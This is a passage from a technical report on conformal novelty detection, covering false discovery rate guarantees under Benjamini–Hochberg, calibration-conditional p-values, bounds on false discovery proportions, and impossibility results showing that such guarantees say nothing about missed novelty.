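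Suppose V = 3 and U = 2, so the ratio V/(1 + U) is 1. By exchangeability, each of these five scores is equally likely to drop out next. With probability 3/5, the score that drops out belongs to a test inlier and the ratio falls to 2/3. With probability 2/5, it belongs to the calibration set and the ratio rises to 3/2. The average is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 3/2 = 1, the same as before. The same calculation works for any V and U, except that once U reaches zero the ratio can only fall. The ratio is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never rises on average.

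The ratio begins at (m − m1)/(n + 1). The procedure stops at the first threshold where its estimate is at most α, and it decides this using only the counts of calibration and test scores above the threshold. A rule of that kind cannot raise the ratio's expected value, so at the stopping point it is still at most (m − m1)/(n + 1). If R inputs lie above the threshold there, the stopping condition gives

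V/R ≤ α(n + 1)/m × V/(1 + U).

The left-hand side is the false discovery proportion, so taking expectations of both sides bounds the FDR by α(n + 1)/m × (m − m1)/(n + 1) = π0α.

This proof needs only exchangeability, which gives conformal BH an advantage over BH with a known inlier distribution. Mary and Roquain simulated scores with the strongest negative correlation the sample size allowed. BH with exact p-values slightly exceeded its target, while the conformal version did not, because its calibration scores were as correlated with the test scores as the test scores were with each other.

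### How close the FDR comes to the limit

Mary and Roquain also proved a lower bound:

(m − m1)/(n + 1) × ⌊α(n + 1)/m⌋ ≤ FDR ≤ π0α.

The lower and upper bounds on the FDR are equal whenever α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, and the FDR is then exactly π0α. For a batch of ten inputs, three of them novel, tested at α = 0.10, the FDR is exactly 0.07 with 99 calibration inputs and between 0.047 and 0.07 with 149. For batches of 1,000 at the same α, the smallest calibration set that makes the bounds equal has 9,999 inputs.

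Marandon and colleagues found a simpler proof, which examines one inlier at a time. Pool the inlier's score with the calibration scores as before, and let K be the number of alarms BH would raise if this inlier owned the highest score in the pool. K does not depend on which score the inlier really owns. It turns out that BH flags the inlier exactly when its p-value is at most αK/m, and that the list then has exactly K entries. (Giving the inlier a higher score changes only p-values that were already below the threshold.)

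The inlier's rank in the pool is uniform whatever K is, so BH flags it with probability ⌊αK(n + 1)/m⌋/(n + 1). Dividing by K gives the inlier's expected contribution to the false discovery proportion. Without rounding down, this would be α/m, and summing over the m − m1 inliers would give π0α. Rounding down can only reduce the total, and has no effect when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

BH flags the same inputs at these values of n whether or not the p-value includes the "+1". In Mary and Roquain's simulations of batches with no novel inputs, leaving out the "+1" pushed the FDR above the target at the other values of n.

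### Storey's correction for the share of inliers

If half the inputs in a batch are novel, BH with a target of 0.10 has an FDR of at most 0.05. A user who knew π0 could run BH at α/π0 instead and find more novel inputs within the same limit. John Storey's correction estimates π0 from the large p-values. Inliers have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with a good score novel inputs rarely have large ones, so most p-values above some level λ belong to inliers. The estimate is

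(1 + number of p-values ≥ λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

If 300 of 1,000 p-values are at least 0.5, the estimate with λ = 0.5 is 301/500, or about 0.6. BH then runs at level 0.10/0.6, or about 0.17.

Bates and colleagues proved that BH corrected with an estimate of π0 still keeps the FDR within its limit when conformal p-values share a calibration set, provided λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). This needed proof because the correction can push the FDR over its limit for PRDS p-values in general. When the calibration scores are low, the p-values are all too small, so BH flags too many inputs. There are also too few large p-values, so the estimate of π0 is too low and the correction loosens BH further.

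Marandon and colleagues extended the result to exchangeable scores and simulated a case in which all the scores, including the calibration scores, shared a random component. When that component was large, applying Storey's correction to ordinary p-values, computed from the known distribution of a single inlier's score, gave an FDR well above the target. With conformal p-values the FDR stayed under control, because shifting every score equally does not change their ranks.

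The correction gains little when novel inputs are rare. If 1% of the batch is novel, even knowing π0 exactly would raise the target only from 0.10 to 0.101. The best choice of λ is unsettled. A common default is 0.5, but setting λ equal to α is more robust to dependence.

*On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* avoids choosing λ by taking the smallest estimate of π0 over all values of λ and multiplying it by a factor slightly above 1 to keep the FDR guarantee. A second version searches for a range of p-values that contains few novel inputs, which helps when some novel inputs score even lower than typical inliers. In a simulated batch of 1,000 inputs, half of them novel and many with large p-values, plain BH flagged about 100 on average. Storey's correction flagged between 101 and 107, depending on λ. The two new methods flagged 108 and 113, with π0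 estimates of 0.79 and 0.71, still well above the true 0.5.

### Batches with no novel inputs

Since every alarm in a batch of inliers is false, the theorem limits the probability of raising any alarm in such a batch to α, on average over calibration sets. It does not limit the number of alarms. In the earlier example with 999 calibration inputs and a batch of 10,000, BH could flag either no inputs or at least 100, so if it raised any alarm in a batch of inliers, someone would have at least 100 inputs to investigate, none of them novel.

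Users can therefore also use BH to test whether a batch contains anything novel, concluding that it does if BH flags at least one input. R. J. Simes proposed this test in 1986. Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025), in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control*, used its validity to justify methods for users who cannot tolerate even one false alarm. One of these, Hochberg's procedure, works like BH but compares the kth smallest p-value with α/(m − k + 1). The usual proof for dependent p-values requires a stronger kind of positive dependence, which Biscio and colleagues showed that conformal p-values lack. The argument from Simes' test does not require it, so Hochberg's procedure still keeps the probability of any false alarm in the batch at or below α.

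Simes' test needs at least a few fairly small p-values. If many inputs are slightly unusual and none is extreme, a test that adds up the evidence, such as Fisher's classic combination test, may do better. Fisher's test computes T = −2 × (log p₁ + … + log pₘ), which is large when many p-values are small. For independent, uniform p-values, T has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no novel inputs when T is in the top 5% of that distribution.

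With conformal p-values, the test rejects too often. Bates and colleagues derived its error rate for large samples, which depends only on the ratio m/n. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test that should be wrong 5% of the time is wrong 20.5% of the time. That is an average over calibration sets, and for the unluckiest tenth of sets the error rate is at least 71.7%. Their formulas give these values for other ratios:

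| Batch size relative to calibration set (m/n) | Average error rate of a nominal 5% test | Error rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

The cause is the pairwise correlation of 1/(n + 2). The variance of T includes the covariance of every pair of its m terms, and together these covariances multiply the variance by about 1 + m/n. T has the right mean but varies much more around it than a chi-square variable would. BH avoids the problem because the FDR is an average of proportions. A bad calibration set can produce hundreds of false alarms in one batch, but the false discovery proportion still cannot exceed 1.

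The correction that Bates and colleagues proved valid for large samples shrinks the distance between T and its expected value, 2m, by a factor of √(1 + m/n). Dividing T itself by this factor would also correct its spread, but it would lower the mean and make the test far too cautious. The valid correction brings the error rate, averaged over calibration sets, back to 5%. The rate for any one calibration set can still differ from 5%, and a user normally has only one.

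## One calibration set, one deployment: average guarantees and guarantees for the case in hand

A bank that holds back 999 legitimate payments for calibration will probably use the same 999 for months. Every hour it tests a new batch of payments and passes the flagged ones to an investigator. A claim that 10% of the bank's alarms are false on average could mean three things. The average could be taken over calibration sets, as if many banks had each drawn their own 999 payments. It could be taken over batches, meaning all the hours in which this bank uses its one set. Or it could be taken over alarms, so that each case the investigator receives counts once.

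The BH guarantee averages over both calibration sets and batches, so one bank can have an FDR of 15% month after month if other banks have lower ones. The guarantee also does not limit the share of false alarms among the alerts in a single batch, which can be above 90% even when the FDR is below 10%.

### How much depends on the calibration set

In the simplest case, a user flags every input with p ≤ α. These are exactly the inputs that score above the ℓth highest calibration score, where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. The false-alarm rate for this calibration set is therefore the share of all inliers that score above it.

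To find how this share varies, we replace each calibration score with the share of inliers that lie above it. If the calibration inputs are independent and the score is continuous, these n shares are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whichever score is used. The false-alarm rate is the ℓth smallest of them, so it has a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, with mean μ = ℓ/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)). Bates and colleagues take the Beta distribution result from a 2012 paper by Vovk.

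With n = 999 and α = 0.01, ℓ is 10 and the distribution is Beta(10, 990). The mean is 0.01, as the average guarantee requires, and the standard deviation is about 0.003. One calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 1.4%, and one in ten gives a rate below 0.6%. At a rate of 1.4%, a bank with a million legitimate payments a month would get 14,000 false alarms a month instead of 10,000. The excess would persist from month to month because the calibration set stays the same.

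The standard deviation is roughly 1/√ℓ of the mean, so precision depends on how many calibration scores lie beyond the threshold. With ten such scores, the standard deviation is about 30% of the mean. Reducing it to 10% requires a hundred such scores, which at α = 0.01 means about 10,000 calibration inputs. For an input that scores higher than every calibration input, ℓ is 1 and the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

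BH often works at this extreme. Suppose a batch has 100 inputs, α is 0.10 and n is 999. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.001, so BH raises an alarm whenever any input outscores all the calibration inputs. On average over calibration sets, this should happen in at most 10% of all-inlier batches. But for one calibration set in ten, at least 0.23% of all inliers outscore the whole set, and BH raises an alarm in more than 20% of all-inlier batches.

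Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta law on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. They split its 530,000 extra images into 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 and used the remaining images to estimate each set's false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.1. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. This was an easy test, since about 1,000 calibration scores lay beyond the threshold and the predicted standard deviation was only 0.003 on a mean of 0.1. Because the law is a theorem, the experiment mainly confirms that images from one collection behave like independent draws.

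### P-values that hold for the set in hand

A user with one fixed threshold can use the Beta law alone to correct for an unlucky calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, flagging at p ≤ 0.006 instead of 0.01 keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets.

BH chooses its threshold after seeing the p-values, so the correction must hold at every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues call a p-value calibration-conditionally valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, an inlier's p-value satisfies P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for all t between 0 and 1. Here P is taken over the new input only. The user chooses δ, the share of calibration sets for which the guarantee may fail.

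They build such p-values from ordinary ones:

1. Choose numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n uniform draws is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n.
2. Compute the ordinary p-value, r/(n + 1).
3. Report bᵣ in its place, or 1 if r = n + 1.

This works because, by the Beta argument, the probability that an inlier's ordinary p-value is at most r/(n + 1) equals the rth smallest of n uniform draws. If all the bounds hold for the calibration set in hand, that probability is at most bᵣ, the value the user reports.

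Once the calibration set is fixed, independent inputs have independent p-values. Any procedure that is valid for independent p-values therefore works on every calibration set for which the bounds hold. Fisher's combination test no longer needs its special correction, and BH keeps the FDR at or below α, where the FDR is now averaged only over batches. Like any guarantee for the calibration set in hand, this one requires independent calibration inputs.

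The remaining choice is the b's. A well-known bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) inequality, adds the same margin to every p-value:

bᵣ = r/n + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.039, so the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.040. (The paper's text gives this figure as above 0.1, which does not agree with its own formula.) At α = 0.10, BH can then flag inputs only if it flags at least 40% of the batch. The margin is much wider than the smallest p-values need, because the smallest of 1,000 uniform draws varies far less than the middle ones, and a constant margin has to be wide enough for the middle.

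Bates and colleagues propose three adjustments that are tighter where it matters. The Simes adjustment uses a generalised form of the inequality behind Simes' test:

bᵣ = 1 − [δ × (i(i − 1)…(i − k + 1)) / (n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1))]^(1/k), where i = n + 1 − r and k = n/2.

When r = 1, the fraction equals 1, so b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n), or about 2 log(1/δ)/n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, b₁ is 0.0046. The formula keeps b₁ this small by raising nearly all p-values above one half to 1, but those p-values would never have led to an alarm.

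The asymptotic adjustment adds a margin proportional to √(r(n − r)), which follows the actual spread of the rth smallest draw, but it is exact only in the limit of large n. The Monte Carlo adjustment combines the Simes and asymptotic adjustments. It lowers the Simes bounds, which are somewhat looser than necessary, wherever the asymptotic curve lies below them. A simulation of uniform draws finds how far the bounds can be lowered before the probability of a failure reaches δ. This takes a few seconds on a personal computer, even with 10,000 calibration inputs.

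For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Ordinary p-value | Simes | Asymptotic | DKWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| 0.100 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The Simes adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by 4.6 but a p-value of 0.025 by only 1.5. The second factor does not shrink to 1 as the calibration set grows. A Simes-adjusted test at level 0.05 is at least as strict as an ordinary test at 0.0375, however large the calibration set. With the asymptotic and Monte Carlo adjustments, the factor at any fixed threshold does shrink to 1 as the calibration set grows.

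### What the stronger guarantee costs

Adjusted p-values are larger, so BH can only lose alarms, and it can lose nearly all of them. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them novel, with α = 0.10. Inlier scores followed a standard normal distribution, and the scores of novel inputs followed the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. For each setting, they drew 400 calibration sets and tested 512 batches with each. The table gives the power they found and the smallest nonzero number of alarms BH can raise, which follows from the smallest attainable p-value.

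| P-values | Power, n = 1,000 | Fewest alarms possible | Power, n = 5,000 | Fewest alarms possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 10 | 0.608 | 2 |
| Simes, δ = 0.20 | 0.050 | 33 | 0.515 | 7 |
| Simes, δ = 0.10 | 0.001 | 46 | 0.481 | 10 |
| Simes, δ = 0.05 | 0.000 | 60 | 0.424 | 12 |

With 1,000 calibration inputs, ordinary BH exceeded its FDR target on 31% of the calibration sets. The Simes adjustment reduced this to at most 2%, but at δ = 0.10 it also reduced the power from 0.557 to 0.001. Power fell this far because an adjusted p-value cannot be lower than 0.0046, and BH flags an input with that p-value only if it flags at least 46 inputs in total. Nearly all of the 50 novel inputs would therefore have to score higher than every calibration input, and with these scores well under half of them typically do. At δ = 0.05, even 50 perfectly detected novel inputs would be too few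 on their own. With 5,000 calibration inputs, this problem mostly disappears, and the adjustment reduces power by about a fifth.

The 2% failure rate also shows that Simes is stricter than the user asked for, since δ = 0.10 would allow failures on up to 10% of calibration sets. But switching to the Monte Carlo adjustment would not have helped in the case with n = 1,000, because its bounds are almost the same as the Simes bounds at the smallest p-values.

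Results on real data range from almost no cost to almost no remaining power. Bates and colleagues applied the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 0.1 to seven standard data sets, using a common anomaly detector called an isolation forest. A tenth of each test batch was novel, the FDR target was 0.2, and BH included Storey's correction. Four of the data sets show the range:

| Data set | FDR exceeded on one data split in ten, ordinary | The same, adjusted | Mean power, ordinary | Mean power, adjusted |
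|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |

The adjustment loses the least power on the datasets where it is least needed. On Shuttle and the credit-card data, BH raises many alarms, so its threshold lies well inside the range of calibration scores, where the adjustment is mild. Even on an unlucky split, the FDR with unadjusted p-values is not far above 0.2 on these datasets. On Mammography, the unadjusted FDR can be much further above 0.2, and the adjustment removes two thirds of the already low power.

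Hennhöfer and Preisach used a harder task, with batches of 100 that contained only five novel inputs and a target of 0.10. They tested three detectors on eight data sets from ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, with 2,000 calibration inputs. In the median case, ordinary BH exceeded its target on 37% of calibration sets. The Simes adjustment with δ = 0.10 reduced this to at most 5% for every combination of detector and data set, but the median power fell from 0.103 to 0.007. All three detectors kept at least half of their power on Shuttle, but none did on the other data sets. The low starting power of 0.103 has other causes, such as weak scores.

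These results suggest that a user who expects few alarms should first look for more calibration data. Other users may find the excess on an unlucky calibration set small enough to accept. Before collecting any test inputs, a user can calculate the smallest nonzero number of alarms the detector can raise from n, m, α and δ. If that number is larger than any plausible number of novel inputs, the stronger guarantee will hold mainly because the detector raises no alarms.

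### Error rates in published benchmarks

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random inlier. This equals the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Researchers estimate the false-alarm rate from a finite set of held-out inliers, so the estimate can be too low by chance, just as it can with a calibration set.

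The bounds b₁, …, bₙ also apply here because they limit the true false-alarm rate at every threshold of the raw score. If a detector flags 25 of 1,000 held-out inliers, the Simes bound with δ = 0.1 limits its true false-alarm rate to 3.9%. This bound holds even if the user picks the threshold after seeing the whole curve.

Novello and colleagues define a conformal AUROC by replacing the observed false-alarm rate with this upper bound. They make the same correction to the FPR95, the share of inliers flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel inputs. Both corrected figures are deliberately pessimistic, as someone certifying a detector would want.

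On OpenOOD, a benchmark for detectors attached to image classifiers, they recalculated the AUROC of 18 methods with δ = 0.01. The correction usually lowered it by one to two points out of 100. For example, a method based on distances to the nearest training images fell from 90.7 to 89.7 on CIFAR-10 when the novel images were similar to those in the data set. That reduction is modest for 99% confidence, but large compared with the differences between methods. In the same test on CIFAR-100, the six best methods are within 0.8 points of one another, and the correction is about 1.5 points.

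The ranking of those six may still be informative. All the methods are tested on the same held-out images, so an unlucky sample tends to affect them in the same direction, and the correction lowers their scores by similar amounts. Judging a difference of 0.8 points would require a test of the difference itself. The correction also doesn't change the other axis of the curve, the share of novel inputs detected, which remains an ordinary estimate for the particular novel images in the benchmark.

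On ADBench, with δ = 0.05, the corrections were larger and varied more between data sets, because many of the test sets are small. Novello and colleagues see this as support for the ADBench makers' earlier conclusion that no method is provably better than the others.

### The share of false alarms in one batch

Even if the calibration set is good and the bank's FDR over all its batches is below 10%, the investigator who opens this hour's list of 40 alarms does not know how many are false. An FDR of 10% could mean four false alarms in every list of 40, or none in nine lists and 40 in the tenth. The second pattern is plausible because inliers are tested against the same calibration set, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

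A bound on the realised FDP can hold with probability at least 1 − δ, though no useful procedure can guarantee one in every batch. The user can count the inputs with p-values of at most t, but doesn't know how many of them are inliers. The inliers' p-values follow the urn law whatever the score, so the user can find a curve G such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of false alarms is at most mG(t) at every threshold t. Dividing mG(t) by the number of alarms at t gives an upper bound on the FDP.

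Gazin and colleagues derived such a curve of the form G(t) = t + λ, where λ depends on n, m and δ. For 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and δ = 0.1, λ ≈ 0.062. The bound on the number of false alarms is then 1,000t + 62, which is 72 at t = 0.01 and therefore uninformative for a list of 50 alarms. If the user had fixed t = 0.01 beforehand, the urn law would have given a limit of 16 with the same confidence. Some of the difference arises because the curve covers every threshold, but most comes from its constant margin, a weakness it shares with the DKWM adjustment.

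In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès replace the formula with a simulation:

1. Draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat the first n as calibration scores and compute p-values for the other m. These have the same joint distribution as the p-values of m real inliers.
2. Find the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99, where F(t) is the share of simulated p-values at or below t.
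3. Repeat this many times and let T be the value that a share 1 − δ of the results do not exceed, after adding one infinite result to the list.
4. Use G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)) between 0.01 and 0.99. Below 0.01, use the value at 0.01.

The square root makes the margin narrow at small thresholds, where users need it to be. The infinite result in step 3 makes the bound valid for any number of simulations and has the same role as the "+1" in a conformal p-value.

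Two refinements tighten the bound further. The first uses the fact that adding ten alarms to a list adds at most ten false ones, so if a list of 50 has at most five false alarms, a list of 60 that contains it has at most 15. The second uses the large p-values to limit how many inliers the batch can contain, whereas the basic bound treats all m inputs as possible inliers. Song, Jin and Candès tested the refined bound on simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them novel. At a nominal confidence of 90%, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs.

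These bounds need only exchangeability, so they apply in some cases where calibration-conditional p-values do not. However, their 90% guarantee is an average over new draws of both the calibration set and the batch. If a bank computes the bound every hour from one calibration set, the fraction of hours in which the bound fails depends on that set and need not be close to a tenth. It may be almost zero if the set is good or more than half if it is bad.

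### Choosing α after seeing the data

Analysts often run BH at 0.05, find only two alarms and try again at 0.10. The theorem behind BH doesn't cover this, because it assumes that α is fixed in advance. Suppose a batch contains only inliers, and the analyst raises α in steps of 0.05 until BH flags something. BH flags everything at α = 1, so the analyst always ends up with at least one alarm, and every alarm is false. The FDP is therefore 1 for every such batch, although the final α averages only about 0.5. The analyst records about one in twenty of these batches as a discovery at α = 0.05.

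A bound that holds at all thresholds at once avoids this problem, because the analyst can look at the whole curve, choose any list and report the bound for it. Song, Jin and Candès compared the two approaches on a related task, selecting pairs of drugs and protein targets that bind strongly. Their hypothetical analyst started at 0.05 and raised α until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final α understated the true share of wrong selections, while the simultaneous bound stayed above that share.

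The comparison is a little unfair to BH, because even an α fixed in advance limits only the average FDP, and the realised FDP would have exceeded it in some runs anyway. The simultaneous bound also has a drawback: because it lets the analyst choose any threshold afterwards, it is conservative at whichever one they choose. Someone who can commit to one α and cares about the long-run average has no reason to use the simultaneous bound.

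### Alarms pooled over many batches

We still have to consider the average over alarms. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 batches of 100 payments each at α = 0.10. Novel inputs are rare, and 990 batches contain none. BH can raise an alarm in 10% of those and still meet this level, so suppose it raises one false alarm in each of 99 batches. The other ten batches contain one novel input each, and BH flags only that input.

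| | Batches | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No novel input, no alarm | 891 | 0 | 0 |
| No novel input, one alarm | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| One novel input, one alarm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99 | 10 |

The FDP is 100% in 99 batches and 0% in the other 901, so it averages 9.9%, which is within the limit BH guarantees. But 99 of the 109 alarms the investigator receives are false. That is 91%, the same share as in the example at the beginning of this report, where the user ignored multiple testing.

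The two percentages differ because the FDR gives every batch the same weight. The 891 batches with no alarms each contribute a zero to the average but give the investigator nothing to check. Over a long deployment, the share of alarms that are false approaches the expected number of false alarms per batch divided by the expected number of alarms per batch. Benjamini and Hochberg decided against this ratio in 1995.

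To bring the pooled share below 10%, the bank could allow only about one false alarm for its ten true ones. At most one of the 990 ordinary batches could then raise an alarm, so α would have to be about 0.001. The BH limit for a single alarm in a batch of 100 would be 0.00001, and a p-value that small requires at least 99,999 calibration payments. Running BH once on all 100,000 payments at α = 0.10 gives the same limit for the tenth smallest p-value, and it would also delay every alarm until the last batch had arrived.

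The figure of 99 false alarms is itself an average over possible calibration sets, but the bank uses a single set of 999 payments for all 1,000 batches. With the worst tenth of sets, more than 200 of the 990 ordinary batches would raise an alarm.

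## Why a bound on false alarms says nothing about missed novelty

Suppose the bank has a lucky calibration set, and fewer than 10% of its alarms are false whichever way it averages them. The bank still does not know how much fraud the detector misses. All the guarantees so far concern inliers, and a detector can satisfy them all while missing every novel input.

### The argument

1. The validity of a p-value concerns inliers only, so it places no restriction on the p-values of novel inputs.
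2. The FDR bound holds whatever p-values the novel inputs have, so it holds even if all of them are 1.
3. A rule that flags at most a share α of inliers leaves an unflagged region that contains at least 1 − α of P0.
4. Novel inputs can come from any distribution other than P0, including one that lies entirely inside the unflagged region.
5. The rule can therefore miss every novel input.

The unflagged region of a conformal detector is easy to find because plain BH never flags an input whose p-value is above α. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.10, it never flags a payment that scores below the hundredth-highest calibration score, whatever else is in the batch, so it would miss all of a thief's payments if they all scored below that level.

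The two useless scores described earlier, one constant and one random, also meet the FDR guarantee. The constant score never raises an alarm, and as Hennhöfer and Preisach point out, such a rule controls the FDR at every level. For the random score, suppose the detector draws each p-value at random between 0 and 1. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, 20 of them novel, BH at α = 0.10 then raises at least one alarm exactly 10% of the time. The flagged inputs are a random selection from the batch, so on average 98% of them are inliers. The FDR is therefore 0.98 × 0.10, or 9.8%, which is within the limit. This holds for every calibration set because the p-values do not depend on the calibration data.

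Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definitions, so the only way to avoid the conclusion is to reject step 4 by assuming something about where novel inputs come from.

### Novelty that looks like part of the reference data

Suppose grocery purchases in one small town make up 0.1% of legitimate payments, and their scores are unremarkable. A gang with stolen cards makes only such purchases, and its payments have exactly the same distribution as the town's legitimate grocery purchases.

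The gang's distribution is very far from P0 by the usual measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Here that event is "a grocery purchase in this town". Its probability is 1 for the gang and 0.001 for legitimate customers, so the distance is 0.999 out of a possible 1. Yet nothing about a single payment by the gang distinguishes it from a legitimate payment in the same town.

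The bank could catch this gang by flagging every grocery purchase in the town, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. But it would have to pick the right town in advance. If we split P0 into 1,000 parts of equal probability, a false-alarm rate of 1% lets the bank flag everything in ten of them, and it would miss a gang that imitates one of the other 990.

This also proves that no detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α can have power above α against every alternative. An inlier is equally likely to come from any of the 1,000 parts, so the false-alarm rate is the average of the rates at which the detector flags each part. If that average is at most α, the detector flags at least one part at a rate of at most α. Its power against novel inputs that match that part is then also at most α.

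The gang is much easier to notice in a batch. Among 1,000 legitimate payments, about one should be a grocery purchase in the town, so if the gang adds 20, the excess is obvious to anyone who counts them. BH does not count them. It uses only the p-values, and the gang's p-values are unremarkable. Some methods, however, learn a new score from the batch itself.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies what can be learned from an unlabelled sample that mixes inliers and novel inputs. If a region contains a share b of inliers and a share s of the mixed data, then at least (s − b)/(1 − b) of the mixed data must be novel. In the example, b is 0.1% and s is about 2.1%, so at least about 2% of the mixed data is novel, ignoring sampling error.

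They also proved that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Novel inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from inliers, so a sample of any size might contain more of them than it appears to. We can therefore use the data to show that novel inputs are present, but not to rule them out.

Even a large excess of unusual inputs can come from either novel inputs or a change in the ordinary ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) derives a limit on power from this ambiguity. Suppose 5% of inputs are novel and are distributed like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs. That unusual range then contains 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of all inputs. Now suppose no inputs are novel, but the ordinary ones have changed so that 14.5% of them fall in the same range. The unlabelled data have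 the same distribution in both cases, so any rule must treat the two cases alike.

If the rule must keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% in the second case, it can flag at most 10% of all inputs in either case. In the first case, it therefore catches at most 0.10/0.145, or 69%, of the novel inputs. A user who knew that ordinary inputs had not changed could flag the whole range and catch every novel input at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

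### A ceiling on power

A conformal detector uses only the scores, so its power depends on how different the scores of novel inputs are from those of inliers. Let d be the total variation distance between the two score distributions. For any given calibration set and threshold, the detector flags the scores in some region. By the definition of d, a novel input's score falls in that region with a probability at most d higher than an inlier's. Averaging over calibration sets gives

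power ≤ α + d.

The same ceiling applies to plain BH, because every input it flags has a p-value of at most α.

If d is zero, the detector does no better than one that flags inputs at random. If d is large, power can be high but need not be. Suppose inlier scores follow a standard normal distribution, novel scores follow the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation, and the calibration set is very large. Then d is about 0.20, and at a threshold of 0.01 the upper bound on power is 21%, but the actual power is 3.4%. With a shift of three standard deviations, the upper bound is 88% and the power is 75%. If the novel scores were instead shifted down by three standard deviations, d would be the same but the power would be almost zero.

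The distance between the score distributions cannot exceed the distance between the input distributions, and it may be much smaller. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) give an example in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Each inlier is a point in the plane with two independent standard normal coordinates. Its score is the negative logarithm of the true density, which depends only on how far the point is from the centre. To create novel inputs, they move every point onto a diagonal line without changing how far it is from the centre. An inlier has zero probability of landing on that line, so the distance between the input distributions is 1. The scores have the same distribution as before, so the distance between the score distributions, d, is 0 and the power equals the false-alarm rate.

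### Impossibility theorems

Zhang and colleagues proved that essentially every score has this weakness, even one based on perfect knowledge of P0, as long as different inputs sometimes share a score. Their proof makes some inputs with a given score more common and others with that score less common, keeping the total probability of each score unchanged. The new distribution of inputs therefore has the same distribution of scores as the original. At every threshold, the detector flags inputs from the new distribution exactly as often as inliers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

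*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the result to several such distributions at once, which the score cannot distinguish from one another either. *GradPCA* (2025) proves similarly that for any detector that gives a yes-or-no answer and any P0, there is a distribution of novel inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

In these theorems, the detector is fixed and the novelty is then chosen to defeat it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead study whether an algorithm can learn to detect novelty as it receives more reference data. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper and considers collections of possible pairs of distributions, one ordinary and one novel. Detection is learnable for a collection if some algorithm approaches the lowest error that its type of classifier can achieve,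 at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

They proved that detection is not learnable if the collection contains all pairs. The difficulty arises where novel inputs and inliers can look the same, because the best decision there depends on how many novel inputs there are, and the reference data contain no information about that. Ordinary classification is easier because the training data include examples of every class.

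Fang and colleagues showed that even when novel inputs never fall where ordinary ones can, detection is not learnable for many standard types of classifier, including fully connected neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any classifier and let the required sample size differ between pairs of ordinary and novel distributions, but detection remained impossible in general. Any finite sample of reference data is compatible with infinitely many such pairs, and an input that is ordinary in one may be novel in another.

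Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that if a share π of inputs is novel, then for any learning rule there are some pairs on which its expected error is at least about π(1 − π). When 2% of inputs are novel, this bound is about 1.96%, only slightly below the 2% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

### Whether real novelty is that hard to detect

The usual reply is that the worst case does not occur in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and identify some that would be sufficient for success.

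The simplest assumption that limits missed novelty is that every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from anywhere an ordinary input can fall. Flagging every input that is more than τ from all the reference inputs then never misses a novel one, and the false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference data fill in the ordinary region. A similar result holds without a fixed gap if the novel inputs are spread out smoothly, because only a few of them can then lie very close to ordinary ones.

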